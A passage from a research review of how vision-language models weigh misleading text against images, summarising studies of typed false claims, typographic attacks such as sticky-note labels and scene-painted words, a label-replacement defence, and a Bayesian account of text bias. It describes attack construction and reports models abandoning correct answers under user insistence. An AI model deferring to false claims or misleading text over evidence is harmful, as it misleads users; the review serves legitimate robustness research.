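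Training worked much better than instructions. The team fine-tuned LLaVA-1.6 7B on 1,000 samples that included true, false and irrelevant text. Its accuracy on photographs rose from 28.7% to 71.3% with false text, but fell by 2 points without added text and by about 5 points with true text. The tuned model made smaller gains on other tasks and hardly any on maths.

Deng and colleagues also offer an explanation based on the training data. A chat model learns from N plain-text examples and M examples with pictures, and N is usually much larger. They derive upper limits on the model's expected error. The limit for inputs with pictures contains the term N/(N+M) × ε, and the limit for plain text contains M/(N+M) × ε, where ε is the largest possible gap between a model's average errors on the two kinds of data. When N is far larger than M, the first term is close to ε and the second is close to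 zero.

The argument makes it plausible that such models handle pictures less well than text. It explains the conflicts less well, because an upper limit on error doesn't show how large the error is, and the argument doesn't cover which source a model follows when two disagree.

### False claims about questions the models had answered correctly

In the 2026 study *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues asked eleven models 2,000 multiple-choice questions about photographs. To ensure that the models could answer from the picture, they kept only the 920 questions that every model answered correctly. Every model's accuracy before any false claim is therefore 100%, so a drop in percentage points equals a drop in percent.

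For each question, the team chose the wrong option to which the models had given the highest average probability. Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote messages arguing for that option in four styles. One photograph shows several birds, the highest of which is flying, and the wrong answer was "sitting". The repetition message only insisted that the bird was sitting, while the logical message cited made-up visual evidence, such as folded wings. Of the other two styles, one claimed expertise and the other used emotional language. Models had to reply in a fixed format, with any extended thinking switched off.

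If a model kept the right answer, the team sent another message in the same style, up to four in all. They stopped once the model changed its answer, so accuracy could not rise from one round to the next. The table gives accuracy in percent, with averages over all four styles.

| Model | All 2,000 questions, no claim | One claim, repetition | One claim, logical | One claim, average | Four rounds, average |
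|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.3 | 62.3 | 90.7 | 84.6 | 79.4 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 26.4 | 79.6 | 69.9 | 66.5 |
| InternVL3 8B | 91.8 | 75.6 | 45.4 | 64.7 | 50.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 88.3 | 81.8 | 42.6 | 64.4 | 56.6 |
| InternVL3 2B | 88.7 | 71.5 | 44.9 | 61.3 | 44.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 89.1 | 75.0 | 43.4 | 59.1 | 36.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B | 79.3 | 31.6 | 49.6 | 49.6 | 35.3 |
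| InternVL3 1B | 75.6 | 38.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 | 25.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 86.7 | 20.8 | 19.2 | 30.3 | 18.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.9 | 59.3 | 10.5 | 27.4 | 21.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 73.9 | 16.9 | 14.0 | 16.3 | 12.0 |

The published tables give different values for two of the four-round averages. For LLaVA-OneVision 7B, one table gives 36.4 and the other 40.8. The higher figure includes a repetition score that rises from 43.2% to 61.0% between the third and fourth rounds, which is impossible under the procedure, so 36.4 is probably right. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, one table gives 22.0, which is the average after three rounds, while the detailed scores for round four give 21.5.

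One typed claim lowered the average model's accuracy from 100% to 52%. GPT-4o mini scored 16.3%, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, so it was clearly following the claims. But 100 minus accuracy is only an upper limit on the share of answers that followed the claim, because a model could also switch to one of the other two wrong options.

Message length explains very little of the loss. Zhang and colleagues tested two models with neutral paragraphs of the same length in place of the false claims. After one round, Qwen2.5-VL 7B still answered 97.8% correctly and GPT-4o 99.2%.

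The 920 questions are easy ones that even InternVL3 1B got right, so harder questions would probably produce more overrides. But the team also chose the most tempting wrong answer for each question, and a random one would have produced fewer. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well, but its result is harder to interpret because it also wrote the claims.

GPT-4o kept the right answer on 80% to 87% of questions when the message offered arguments, expertise or emotion, but on only 26.4% when the user just insisted. Most of the open models showed the opposite pattern. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the commercial models' strong training to follow instructions is responsible. If so, GPT-4o's low score reflects deference to the user and has little to do with how it weighs pictures against words.

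Adding a reminder to examine the image carefully raised the commercial models' averages by 4 to 9 points, more than the warning did on SCAM. GPT-4o mini still got only 22.9% right.

Results also varied by question type. Averaged over models and styles, the first claim overturned 47.9% of correct answers about what an object was and 78.1% of those that needed reasoning or outside knowledge. The object questions are the closest match to a label test. Weighted by the number of questions, the published rates by type average about 56%, while the rates by model average 48%, so the two breakdowns can't cover exactly the same answers.

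### Size and typed claims

Zhang and colleagues conclude that scaling up helps. After one contradicting claim, the largest model in each of the three open families outscored the smallest, by 34 points for Qwen2.5-VL, 23 for InternVL3 and 10 for LLaVA-OneVision.

Most of the LLaVA-OneVision gain came from resisting plain insistence, against which the 7B model kept 75.0% of its answers, compared with 31.6% for the 0.5B model. Against the logical messages, the 7B model did worse, keeping 43.4% compared with 49.6%. After four rounds, the two were only about a point apart on average. InternVL3 gained most of its resistance between 1B and 2B, with just 3.4 points more at 8B after one claim.

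None of these open models exceeds 8 billion parameters, so they are all smaller than the range in which the rates on SCAM dropped. Deng and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.6 models that reach that range. Their ratio on photographs fell by about 11 points from 7B to 13B and 7 more at 34B, but on documents it fell by only 5 points in total. Since the 34B model has a different backbone, even these modest reductions might not come from size.

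Among commercial models, the gap between the small and large versions was wide. GPT-4o kept 54 points more than GPT-4o mini, and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 57 more than Gemini 2.5 Flash. As on SCAM, these gaps can't be attributed to size alone.

### Telling the model which source to report

In the tests by Deng and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, the model had to work out which source should decide the answer. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) told the model which source to use in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* They paired a picture with a caption naming a random wrong class, such as a dog with "A photo of a cat", and asked either what was in the image or what the caption said. A model could therefore wrongly give the caption's class when asked about the image, or the image's class when asked about the caption.

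The models tested were the 7B versions of LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision. The pictures came from five collections, four of objects and one of birds, with a question about colour for the birds. Accuracy fell for almost every model and collection when the other source disagreed, and most wrong answers matched the class in that source.

InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision lost far more accuracy when they had to report the caption, which means they often named the object in the picture instead. Hua and colleagues call this blind faith in the image and present it as a correction to Deng and colleagues. On two of the collections, LLaVA-1.5 instead gave the caption's answer when the question was about the picture.

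Qwen2.5-VL depended on the collection. Its accuracy, in percent, with a conflicting source present:

| Collection | Asked about the image | Asked about the caption |
|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC (objects) | 91.7 | 86.0 |
| ImageNet100 (objects) | 88.3 | 86.6 |
| CUB-Color (colour of a bird) | 59.4 | 78.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 34.5 | 98.3 |
| CIFAR-100 (objects) | 31.4 | 98.4 |

The same model was right about the picture nine times in ten on Pascal VOC and about one time in three on the CIFAR collections. CIFAR pictures are only 32 pixels wide and contain much less information, which may explain much of the difference. Rates from tiny or blurry pictures are not good evidence of how the model treats ordinary photographs.

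Hua and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on the models' internal vectors. The classifiers could identify both the object in the picture and the object in the caption, and could tell whether the two agreed, so the models had the information they needed. The team also measured whether the picture or the caption dominated the vectors in the last layer. They sorted the vectors into as many groups as there were classes and checked whether the groups matched the pictures or the captions more closely. The more closely the groups matched the requested source, the more accurate the model was, with a correlation of 0.94 across all models, collections and questions.

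They also found attention heads in Qwen2.5-VL that influence the choice. Multiplying the output of one head by ten raised accuracy on Pascal VOC by 3.5 points when the question was about the image and by 6.3 points when it was about the caption. Another head pushed the model towards the picture regardless of the question. Strengthening it raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 12.9 points when the question was about the image, but lowered accuracy on Pascal VOC by 31 points when the question was about the caption. Like Hu's experiment with InternVL3.5, this suggests that the model resolves the conflict after it has processed both the image and the text.

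### One problem in the picture, another in the message

Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026), in *Which Source Wins?*, presented the image and the text as equal sources. They turned a written arithmetic problem into an image, paired it with a different typed problem, and labelled the two "Source A" and "Source B", swapping the labels on alternate items. The model's answer matched one problem or the other. A second test of 229 items paired a chart with a typed report that gave a different figure for the same question.

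The team made one source progressively harder to read while keeping the other clean. They blurred the image or added noise to it, or they deleted and replaced characters in the typed text. In six open models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, they tracked the average log-probability per token of the typed source's answer minus that of the image's answer. A positive value means the model favours the typed source, and an increase of 1 multiplies the ratio of the two per-token probabilities by about 2.7.

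The table shows how much more the preference moved when the typed text became hard to read than when the image did. A negative number means the image mattered more. These shifts in preference can't be converted into override rates.

| Model | Arithmetic, GSM8K | Arithmetic, SVAMP | Charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 2B | +1.11 | +1.39 | −1.22 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | +0.06 | −0.73 | −1.36 |
| Idefics3 8B | +3.88 | +6.00 | −2.18 |
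| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | +1.95 | +3.52 | −1.16 |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | +0.62 | +1.23 | −0.28 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision 4B | +1.31 | +3.55 | −0.96 |

On arithmetic, five of the six models reacted more to damaged typed text than to damaged images. Heavily blurring the image moved LLaVA-1.6 7B by only 0.006 on the larger set, while damaging the typed problem moved it by 0.645. Blurring probably had little effect because the model was already answering from the typed problem. Ghosh and colleagues note that several of the models initially preferred the typed source.

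On the charts, the pattern reversed for all six. It stayed reversed when the team replaced each chart with an image of a plain table, so the bars and axes can't be the whole explanation. The typed report stated the needed figure, whereas a reader of the chart had to find it, so a little blur may have reduced accuracy on the chart much more. The reversal remained after the team adjusted for how much each kind of damage lowered accuracy when a model had only that source, but they estimated this effect from just three levels of damage.

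Two newer commercial models, GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash, showed an effect in the same direction on the charts. GPT-5.6-Luna also matched the open models on arithmetic. The team could judge these two only by their written answers, because the services don't reveal the models' probabilities.

### Which models lean towards typed text

LLaVA-1.6 favoured typed text most consistently. All three sizes answered from the text in at least two thirds of the counted conflicts on photographs, documents and maths. The smaller commercial models (GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash) also often followed the text. Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro were best at answering from the picture, as was GPT-4o except when the user insisted. InstructBLIP tended to answer from the picture even when the question was about the caption.

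The studies disagree most about LLaVA-OneVision 7B. Hua and colleagues found that it favoured the image, but Zhang and colleagues found that it abandoned 41% of its correct answers after a single typed claim. Ghosh and colleagues found that it reacted strongly to damaged typed text on arithmetic and more to damaged images on charts. These results are compatible if the model's preference for text or image depends on the role of the text. A short caption with a wrong noun provides less reason to doubt a clear photograph than a user's argument for a particular option does.

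Results for Qwen-VL models also vary by dataset. Qwen2-VL 7B had a ratio of 29% on photographs and 70% on maths, and Qwen2.5-VL 7B was reliable on one collection of object pictures but mostly wrong on another. I would be wary of any ranking that gives such a model a single rate for typed text.

### The same models with words in the picture

Five models have rates for both conditions, though from different studies. All figures are percentages. The first column of figures shows how often each model followed SCAM's handwritten notes. The second shows the text preference ratio from Deng and colleagues on everyday photographs, and the last shows the share of correct answers lost after one claim in the study by Zhang and colleagues.

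| Model | Word on a note in the picture | Typed false description | Typed false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.2 | 27.1 | 30.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.3 | 52.4 | 83.7 |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 41.6 | 85.5 | not tested |
| LLaVA-1.6 13B | 42.0 | 74.4 | not tested |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 15.2 | 67.6 | not tested |

The rate was higher for typed text than for notes in every model, by at least 24 points. The 34B version of LLaVA-1.6 was misled by notes far less often than the smaller versions, but its advantage was much smaller when the false statement was typed.

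The gap probably overstates the effect of typing text in the message instead of putting it in the picture. SCAM's words are unrelated to the objects beside them, while the typed statements supported a plausible wrong answer. In the 2024 tests of GPT-4V, plausibility also made a large difference for text inside pictures. None of these studies gave a model the same false statement once in the picture and once in the message, which would settle the question. The arithmetic test by Ghosh and colleagues comes closest because its images contain only writing. In that test, most of the small open models relied more on the typed version.

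Claude can't be compared in this way because Deng and colleagues probably tested an older Sonnet than the Claude Sonnet 4 in SCAM, since they cite Anthropic's documentation for Claude 3. Claude was ahead of GPT-4o on typed text but behind it on handwritten notes.

The caption results also suggest that poor reading was not the only reason InstructBLIP resisted small printed labels in 2024. Reading a typed caption doesn't depend on image resolution, and InstructBLIP still favoured the picture.

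## 2026: newer releases on the same labelled pictures

A later model's lower rate proves little if its pictures were easier, and few tests give different releases the same pictures. The largest such test is in *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, August 2026), which ran four chat models on 8,558 labelled pictures from existing collections. The paper proposes a defence that finds the text likely to affect an answer, replaces it with two unrelated words in turn, and accepts the new answer only if both versions lead to it. To measure the gain, it also tested every model without the defence, and those scores are useful for comparing releases.

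The models are Qwen2.5-VL 7B, LLaVA-OneVision 8B, InternVL3.5 8B and GPT-4.1 mini. They came out after LLaVA-1.6 and GPT-4o mini, but all four date from 2024 or 2025, so none was new when the study appeared.

### Four models on four picture sets

Two of the four sets come from SCAM, one with handwritten sticky notes and one with printed ones, and each has 1,162 pictures. The third has 1,572 pictures from *SceneTAP* by Cao, Xing and colleagues (2024), in which the false word looks like part of the scene. The last has 4,662 pictures from SELF (2024), with labels that models proposed, usually the name of a lookalike. The table gives accuracy on the labelled pictures in percent.

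| Model | SCAM, handwritten | SCAM, printed | SceneTAP | SELF | All pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 99.1 | 99.0 | 86.8 | 54.8 | 72.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 89.7 | 89.2 | 71.9 | 17.1 | 46.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 8B | 92.9 | 86.8 | 72.3 | 11.3 | 43.8 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 78.7 | 67.6 | 59.3 | 4.5 | 33.2 |

The last column mostly reflects SELF, which makes up more than half of the pictures. If each set counted equally, Qwen2.5-VL would score 67% instead of 47%.

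The kind of label matters at least as much as the model. Qwen2.5-VL was wrong on about 10% of the sticky notes, 28% of the SceneTAP pictures and 83% of SELF. For GPT-4.1 mini, the figures were 1%, 13% and 45%. The sets differ in more than their labels, however. SELF has the lookalike labels, but it also asks about breeds, car models and aircraft that the models often can't tell apart anyway.

InternVL3.5 scored 4.5% on SELF, which is below chance for any list of up to 20 options. Qraitem and colleagues' 2024 lists had at most seven, so the labels must have pulled the model towards wrong answers, as they did with LLaVA-1.5 that year.

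Lu and colleagues don't publish each model's clean accuracy on these sets, but they tested the three open models on clean pictures from the aircraft and dish collections that SELF draws on. InternVL3.5 got 41.5% of the aircraft and 67.6% of the dishes right, Qwen2.5-VL 64.6% and 75.7%, and LLaVA-OneVision 58.9% and 77.3%. The answer options may have differed, but these scores are so far above those on the labelled pictures that the difficulty of the pictures can't explain most of the loss.

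The other result is the recovery rate, the share of label-caused errors that the defence corrected. For Qwen2.5-VL, the defence raised accuracy from 46.8% to 78.0% and spoiled 0.8% of the answers that were already right, so it corrected about 31.6% of all answers. Its recovery rate was 73.9%. Dividing 31.6 by 0.739 gives 42.8, so the labels caused errors on at most about 43% of the pictures. This is an upper limit because some of the corrected answers may have been wrong on the clean picture too. The same calculation for all four models gives:

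| Model | Errors on labelled pictures, % | Errors the label caused, at most, % |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 27 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 53 | 43 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 8B | 56 | 40 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 67 | 43 |

InternVL3.5 has the lowest accuracy of the four models, but the upper limit on its label-caused errors is the same as Qwen2.5-VL's. At least a third of InternVL3.5's errors would also have happened on the clean pictures.

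### Against the 2025 scores on SCAM

SCAM's photographs are the best for comparing model generations, because twelve earlier models answered questions about the same notes. The question format also seems to match, since Lu and colleagues describe a fixed multiple-choice question, but they don't print its wording.

The two studies may still differ in how they scored the few replies that fitted neither option. Westerhoff and colleagues seem to have left them out, and Lu and colleagues may have counted them as errors, which could move a score by about a point. No model appears in both studies, so there is no shared score to compare. Gaps of two or three points between the studies therefore mean little.

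If the format is the same, the following rate is 100 minus accuracy. All rates are percentages.

| Model | Study | Handwritten word | Printed word |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | Westerhoff and colleagues | 41.6 | 38.6 |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | Westerhoff and colleagues | 15.2 | 14.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | Westerhoff and colleagues | 15.3 | 12.9 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | Lu and colleagues | 21.3 | 32.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Lu and colleagues | 10.3 | 10.8 |
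| LLaVA-OneVision 8B | Lu and colleagues | 7.1 | 13.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Lu and colleagues | 0.9 | 1.0 |

LLaVA-OneVision followed the handwritten word about a sixth as often as LLaVA-1.6 7B, a model of nearly the same size. GPT-4.1 mini followed it on 10 or 11 pictures, compared with 178 for GPT-4o mini and 37 for the full GPT-4o. Sampling error and the treatment of stray replies are much too small to explain these gaps. A different prompt could in principle produce a gap of 30 points, since LLaVA-1.5 improved by about that much on another set when it described the picture before answering. Nothing in the description of the test suggests that Lu and colleagues asked the models to describe the pictures first.

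In the 2025 scores, every open model with 13 billion parameters or fewer followed the handwritten word more than 41% of the time, and only larger models did much better. Qwen2.5-VL 7B and LLaVA-OneVision 8B now do better than nearly all of those larger models. So the drop in that rate between 13 and 27 billion parameters probably came from the model families tested, and a small model can follow the word less often if its makers build and train it differently.

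InternVL3.5 is the most recent of the three open models, but it has the highest override rate by a wide margin. On printed words, it is only 6 points better than LLaVA-1.6 7B.

Printed text misled InternVL3.5 and LLaVA-OneVision more often than handwriting did, by 11 and 6 points respectively. Handwriting misled the twelve earlier models slightly more often on average. A comparison between generations that used only printed words would therefore have made LLaVA-OneVision look worse than it does with handwriting.

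Lu and colleagues also tried a longer prompt, which Qraitem and colleagues had proposed in 2025. It asks the model to look for suspicious text or logos first and then answer with that in mind. InternVL3.5's following rate fell to 10.6% on handwriting and 9.0% on print, and Qwen2.5-VL's fell to about 3% on both. LLaVA-OneVision's rate on handwriting rose from 7.1% to 13.1%, which was higher than InternVL3.5's. The prompt helped little on SELF, where it raised accuracy by at most 6 points and lowered GPT-4.1 mini's by 4.

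GPT-4.1 mini is close to the limit of what SCAM can measure. Its rate of 0.9% on the labelled pictures could be largely ordinary error, since GPT-4o mini chose the wrong option on 0.6% of the clean ones.

### Words painted into the scene

Cao and colleagues wanted false words that looked like part of the scene. In most tests, the word sits on the picture like a caption, and a person would notice it at once. GPT-4o uses the picture, the question and the right answer to choose one to three words that suggest a wrong answer. A segmentation program then divides the picture into numbered regions, and GPT-4o picks one where text would be plausible and near the subject of the question. After GPT-4o reviews the plan, an image generator adds the word. In one example, the word "veggies" appears on the wall above a freezer of ice cream.

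They compared these pictures with plain ones and with ones that had the same kind of word pasted in the centre. The table gives error rates in percent for GPT-4o, the only commercial model with published rates in the study, and for LLaVA-1.5.

| Questions | GPT-4o, no word | GPT-4o, centre | GPT-4o, in scene | LLaVA-1.5, no word | LLaVA-1.5, centre | LLaVA-1.5, in scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
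| Objects, two options | 0.2 | 6.4 | 7.8 | 1.2 | 43.8 | 39.4 |
| Visual attributes, two options | 3.1 | 10.8 | 14.9 | 10.8 | 19.5 | 28.2 |
| Counting, two options | 2.4 | 6.8 | 15.3 | 16.3 | 46.1 | 65.0 |
| Reasoning, two options | 6.6 | 26.0 | 39.0 | 9.7 | 42.9 | 44.3 |
| Driving scenes, open answer | 47.1 | 50.9 | 73.4 | 65.6 | 68.3 | 80.0 |
| Everyday scenes, open answer | 35.6 | 39.8 | 52.4 | 27.4 | 32.6 | 55.4 |

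These figures must be error rates, because GPT-4o's rate on the driving questions is 47.1% even with no text added. Cao and colleagues call them attack success rates and define success as the model answering with the added text. For the open questions, the best estimate of the word's effect is the increase over the first column, which is 26 points on driving scenes and 17 on everyday ones.

Fitting the word into the scene made no clear difference to how well GPT-4o named objects. It made 39 errors in 500 instead of 32, which could be chance, and LLaVA-1.5 did slightly better with the painted word than with the pasted one. The method worked better on questions that the picture answers less directly. Compared with a word in the centre, it more than doubled GPT-4o's error rate on counting and raised it by 13 percentage points on reasoning.

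Cao and colleagues also printed some of the words, stuck them up in four real scenes and photographed the scenes. These photographs misled chat models too, but four scenes are too few to show how often this happens.

The two-option pictures allow another comparison between generations. The percentages that Cao and colleagues published fit 500 object pictures, 195 attribute pictures, 380 for counting and 497 for reasoning. The total is 1,572, exactly the number in the SceneTAP column of Lu and colleagues, so the two teams very probably used the same pictures. Adding up the errors gives one accuracy for each of the older models:

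| Model | Accuracy on the 1,572 pictures, % | Study |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 54.3 | Cao and colleagues |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 59.3 | Lu and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 71.9 | Lu and colleagues |
| LLaVA-OneVision 8B | 72.3 | Lu and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 79.6 | Cao and colleagues |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 86.8 | Lu and colleagues |

Without added words, GPT-4o scored 96.9% and LLaVA-1.5 scored 91.3% on these questions. The models rank in nearly the same order as on SCAM. GPT-4.1 mini beats GPT-4o, two of the newer open models are far ahead of LLaVA-1.5, and InternVL3.5 is only 5 points ahead of LLaVA-1.5. GPT-4o planned the words and their positions, so the pictures may be unusually hard for it.

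The improvement on SceneTAP's pictures is also smaller than on SCAM's notes. GPT-4.1 mini followed almost none of SCAM's words but still got about one in eight SceneTAP pictures wrong.

### The word's meaning and its appearance

Before designing their defence, Lu and colleagues tested what gives a label its effect. They asked Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision the same multiple-choice questions about several versions of each of 600 pictures, 200 each from SCAM, SceneTAP and SELF. Averaged over the two models, accuracy was 88.92% on the clean pictures and 57.08% on the labelled ones.

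Lu and colleagues then changed the lettering in ten ways. Five kept the word but altered its look by blurring it, lowering its contrast, changing its font, rotating it by six degrees or halving its size. With these changes, average accuracy rose to 64.64%, which recovers about a quarter of the loss. The other five changed or removed the meaning by replacing the word with a vague one such as "object", replacing it with meaningless characters, corrupting 40% of its characters, deleting it or covering it with a blank patch. With these, accuracy rose to 86.57%, which recovers over 90% of the loss.

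Deleting or covering the word mostly restores the clean picture, so those two versions are weak tests of whether the word's meaning matters. The other three leave lettering in place. If the first two did no better than the clean pictures, the other three must have averaged at least 85%. So letters on the picture do little harm unless they spell something relevant. This agrees with the Stroop tests, where a matching word in the same lettering helps the model.

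The appearance changes were mild, and the words presumably stayed readable, unlike the smallest letters that barely affected InstructBLIP in 2024. Larger changes in appearance could therefore still matter.

In a second experiment, Lu and colleagues tested which meanings lower accuracy. They replaced the label in each of 1,810 pictures from SCAM and SceneTAP with four kinds of words, based on whether the word could answer the question and whether the picture supported it. They also removed the answer options, so the models had to reply in their own words. When the new word could answer the question, accuracy was 10 to 12 points higher if the picture supported the word. When the word was unrelated to the question, the picture's support made little difference.

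Cao and colleagues seem to have found the reverse in a small trial with LLaVA-1.5. They put four kinds of word in the centre of 100 pictures, and the most harmful kind both suited the question and belonged in the scene. In their illustration, the question is "What is on this left wrist?", and "bracelet" meets both conditions while "Jessica" meets neither. The two results may be compatible because the definitions differ. Cao and colleagues count a word as belonging in the scene if it names something in the picture or closely related to what the picture shows, but the word is still a wrong answer. Lu and colleagues require the picture to support the word, so it is at least close to the truth.

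The same experiment gives a rare estimate for open questions. Replacing the misleading label with a word unrelated to the question or the picture raised accuracy by 8.4 points for Qwen2.5-VL and 6.0 for LLaVA-OneVision, nearly back to the clean level. When the questions came with answer options, the defence, which makes the same kind of replacement, raised accuracy by about 13 and 14 points on a similar mix of pictures. This suggests that the models are more likely to follow the false word when it also appears in a list of options. The comparison is loose because Lu and colleagues left some of the more complex pictures out of the open-question test.

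### Models released since late 2025

The most recent models have been tested on tasks other than naming the depicted object. The closest test is in *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection* (Lee, Kim and Lee, September 2026), which asked models "Is this image real or fake?" about photographs and AI-generated images, with a false answer written at the top of each. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Qwen3.8 24B and GLM-4.6V-Flash, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

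A false answer counted only if the model had judged the same image correctly without text, so the following rate is conditional. As a control, Lee and colleagues wrote two random words, such as "piano basket", on the image. The table gives the percentage of answers that flipped on 2,500 images. "Direct" means that the model answered at once, and "reasoning" means that it wrote out its reasoning first.

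| Model | Photograph, "FAKE" | Photograph, random words | AI image, "REAL" | AI image, random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.9 | 6.7 | 45.2 | 3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61.0 | 8.9 | 37.2 | 6.9 |
| Qwen3.8 24B, direct | 42.4 | 15.8 | 43.3 | 4.7 |
| Qwen3.8 24B, reasoning | 87.1 | 24.6 | 68.8 | 14.6 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash, direct | 81.9 | 15.8 | 5.9 | 2.4 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash, reasoning | 77.4 | 15.4 | 6.0 | 2.3 |

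These rates are many times higher than GPT-4.1 mini's on the sticky notes, but the tasks are very different. Without any text, GPT-5.4 recognised only 48.7% of the AI-generated images and Claude Sonnet 5 only 41.8%, because both called most images real. A model that can't tell from the picture has good reason to use other information. A file path with the folder name "fake" changed Claude Sonnet 5's verdict on 97.4% of the photographs, and a person might well have believed it too. A path that implied a real photograph changed only 13.8% of its verdicts on AI images.

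Asking models to reason before answering made results worse in 42 of 48 comparisons, although in 2024 asking LLaVA-1.5 to describe the picture had helped it a great deal. In Lee and colleagues' printed examples, the model cites the added text as evidence for its verdict. The difference may come from the question, because a description usually names the object but may contain nothing about an image's origin as definite as the word "REAL".

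Lee and colleagues also compared three sizes of Qwen3.5 on 100 photographs and 100 AI images. The word "FAKE" on a photograph changed 56.7% of the right answers for the 4B model, 90.4% for the 9B and 88.8% for the 27B. The rise from 4B to 9B is well outside sampling error, but the difference between the two larger models isn't. The larger models were no better at resisting the label, even though the 27B model was the best of the three at the task itself.

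*SIGNPOST-Bench* (2026) adds misleading text to pictures of places and asks models where they are. When models were asked to name the country, the rate at which text dominated the answer was 37.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, released in 2025, and 56.8% for GPT-4o mini. Gemini's rate varied from 24.3% to 62.5% between picture collections. Written signs are often the best clue to a country, so following them is less clearly a mistake than misnaming an object because of a written label. The test covers only these two models on this question, but the later one had the lower rate on the same pictures.

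*Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) tests some of the newest commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each of its 300 images has two texts on top of each other, one in sharp outlines and one in soft shading. The images show no object, so the test can't give an override rate, but it does show which text the models can read. At 512 pixels wide, they transcribed the outlined text exactly in 80% to 99.7% of cases and the shaded text in at most 1%. At 64 pixels, the outlines vanished and the models read the shaded text in at least 93.7% of cases. People read both texts in 96% of the larger images. In a test with soft lettering at full size, these models would therefore seem almost immune to labels because they would rarely be able to read them.

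No team appears to have published how often any GPT-5 or GPT-6 model, Gemini 2.5, 3 or 4, or Claude 4.5 to 5.5 follows a written object label over the picture. For Qwen3-VL, the only rates for text inside the picture come from the colour-word tests, and later Qwen models have results only from the authenticity test. The newest model with a score on SCAM's photographs is InternVL3.5, from August 2025.

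## October 2026: separating strength of evidence from bias towards text

Qwen2.5-VL 7B was wrong on about 10% of SCAM's sticky notes and 83% of the pictures in SELF. A model may give the text's answer because the text is stronger evidence than the picture, or because the model gives text more weight than that evidence justifies. How often a model follows the text doesn't separate these two effects. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) measured them separately in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, using typed passages that contradict an image.

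*When Modalities Conflict* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had taken a first step by giving six LLaVA and Qwen-VL models pictures of coloured shapes with contradicting descriptions. The study made both the pictures and the descriptions harder in stages. An easy description named the colour of a square, while a hard one compared the colour to a morpho butterfly's wings. The study also estimated how uncertain each model was when given only the picture or only the text. In all six models, the share of answers that followed the text fell steadily as uncertainty from the text rose relative to uncertainty from the picture.

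The models differed in when they followed the text and the picture equally often. LLaVA did so when the two were about equally uncertain or the text was somewhat more uncertain, whereas Qwen-VL did so only when the text was clearly more certain. Qwen2-VL followed the picture more often than Qwen2.5-VL because more of these particular pictures were easy for it, but Qwen2.5-VL had the stronger bias towards pictures.

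A smooth curve of this kind doesn't show how a model combines the sources, because a model that always adopts the more certain source could produce the same averages as one that adds the two. Barua and colleagues wrote a rule for adding them and tested it against the alternatives.

### The formula and how they measure each term

Every conflict has two candidate answers. In one example, the photograph shows a clear blue sky, the passage describes it as overcast and gray, and the question asks what colour the sky is. The log-odds of the text answer are the natural logarithm of the probability of "gray" divided by the probability of "blue". Zero means that the two are equally likely, a positive number favours the text and a negative one favours the image. The formula is:

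log-odds of the text answer = (text weight × text evidence) + (image weight × image evidence) + prior

The team obtains the terms by giving the model the same question four times and scoring the same two answers each time:

- With the question alone, the log-odds are the prior, meaning the model's preference between "gray" and "blue" before it has any evidence.
- With the passage and the question, the log-odds minus the prior are the text evidence.
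- With the image and the question, the log-odds minus the prior are the image evidence. This is usually negative because the image supports the other answer.
- With everything together, the log-odds are the preference that the formula has to predict.

The weights can't be determined from a single prompt, so the team estimates them for each model and question set by finding the two numbers that bring the predictions closest to the measured preferences. The bias is the text weight divided by the image weight, so a value above 1 means that the model is biased towards text.

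The formula comes from Bayes' rule, under which the log-odds after seeing evidence equal the prior log-odds plus the strength of the evidence. If the passage and the image are independent given the true answer, their strengths add and both weights equal 1. Psychologists use similar models for conflicts between human senses, and they often need unequal weights to describe what people do.

Suppose the question alone gives a model log-odds of 0.2 for the text answer, the passage raises them to 4.2 and the image lowers them to −2.8. The text evidence is 4 and the image evidence is −3. With a text weight of 0.7 and an image weight of 0.9, the formula gives 2.8 − 2.7 + 0.2 = 0.3, which is a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−0.3), or 57%. The model slightly favours the text although it gives the image more weight, because the passage supplied more evidence. With both weights at 1, the probability of the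 text answer would be 77%. If a blur halved the image evidence to −1.5, the original weights would give 84%, although the model's bias had not changed.

### 2,765 conflicts, blurred and scrambled

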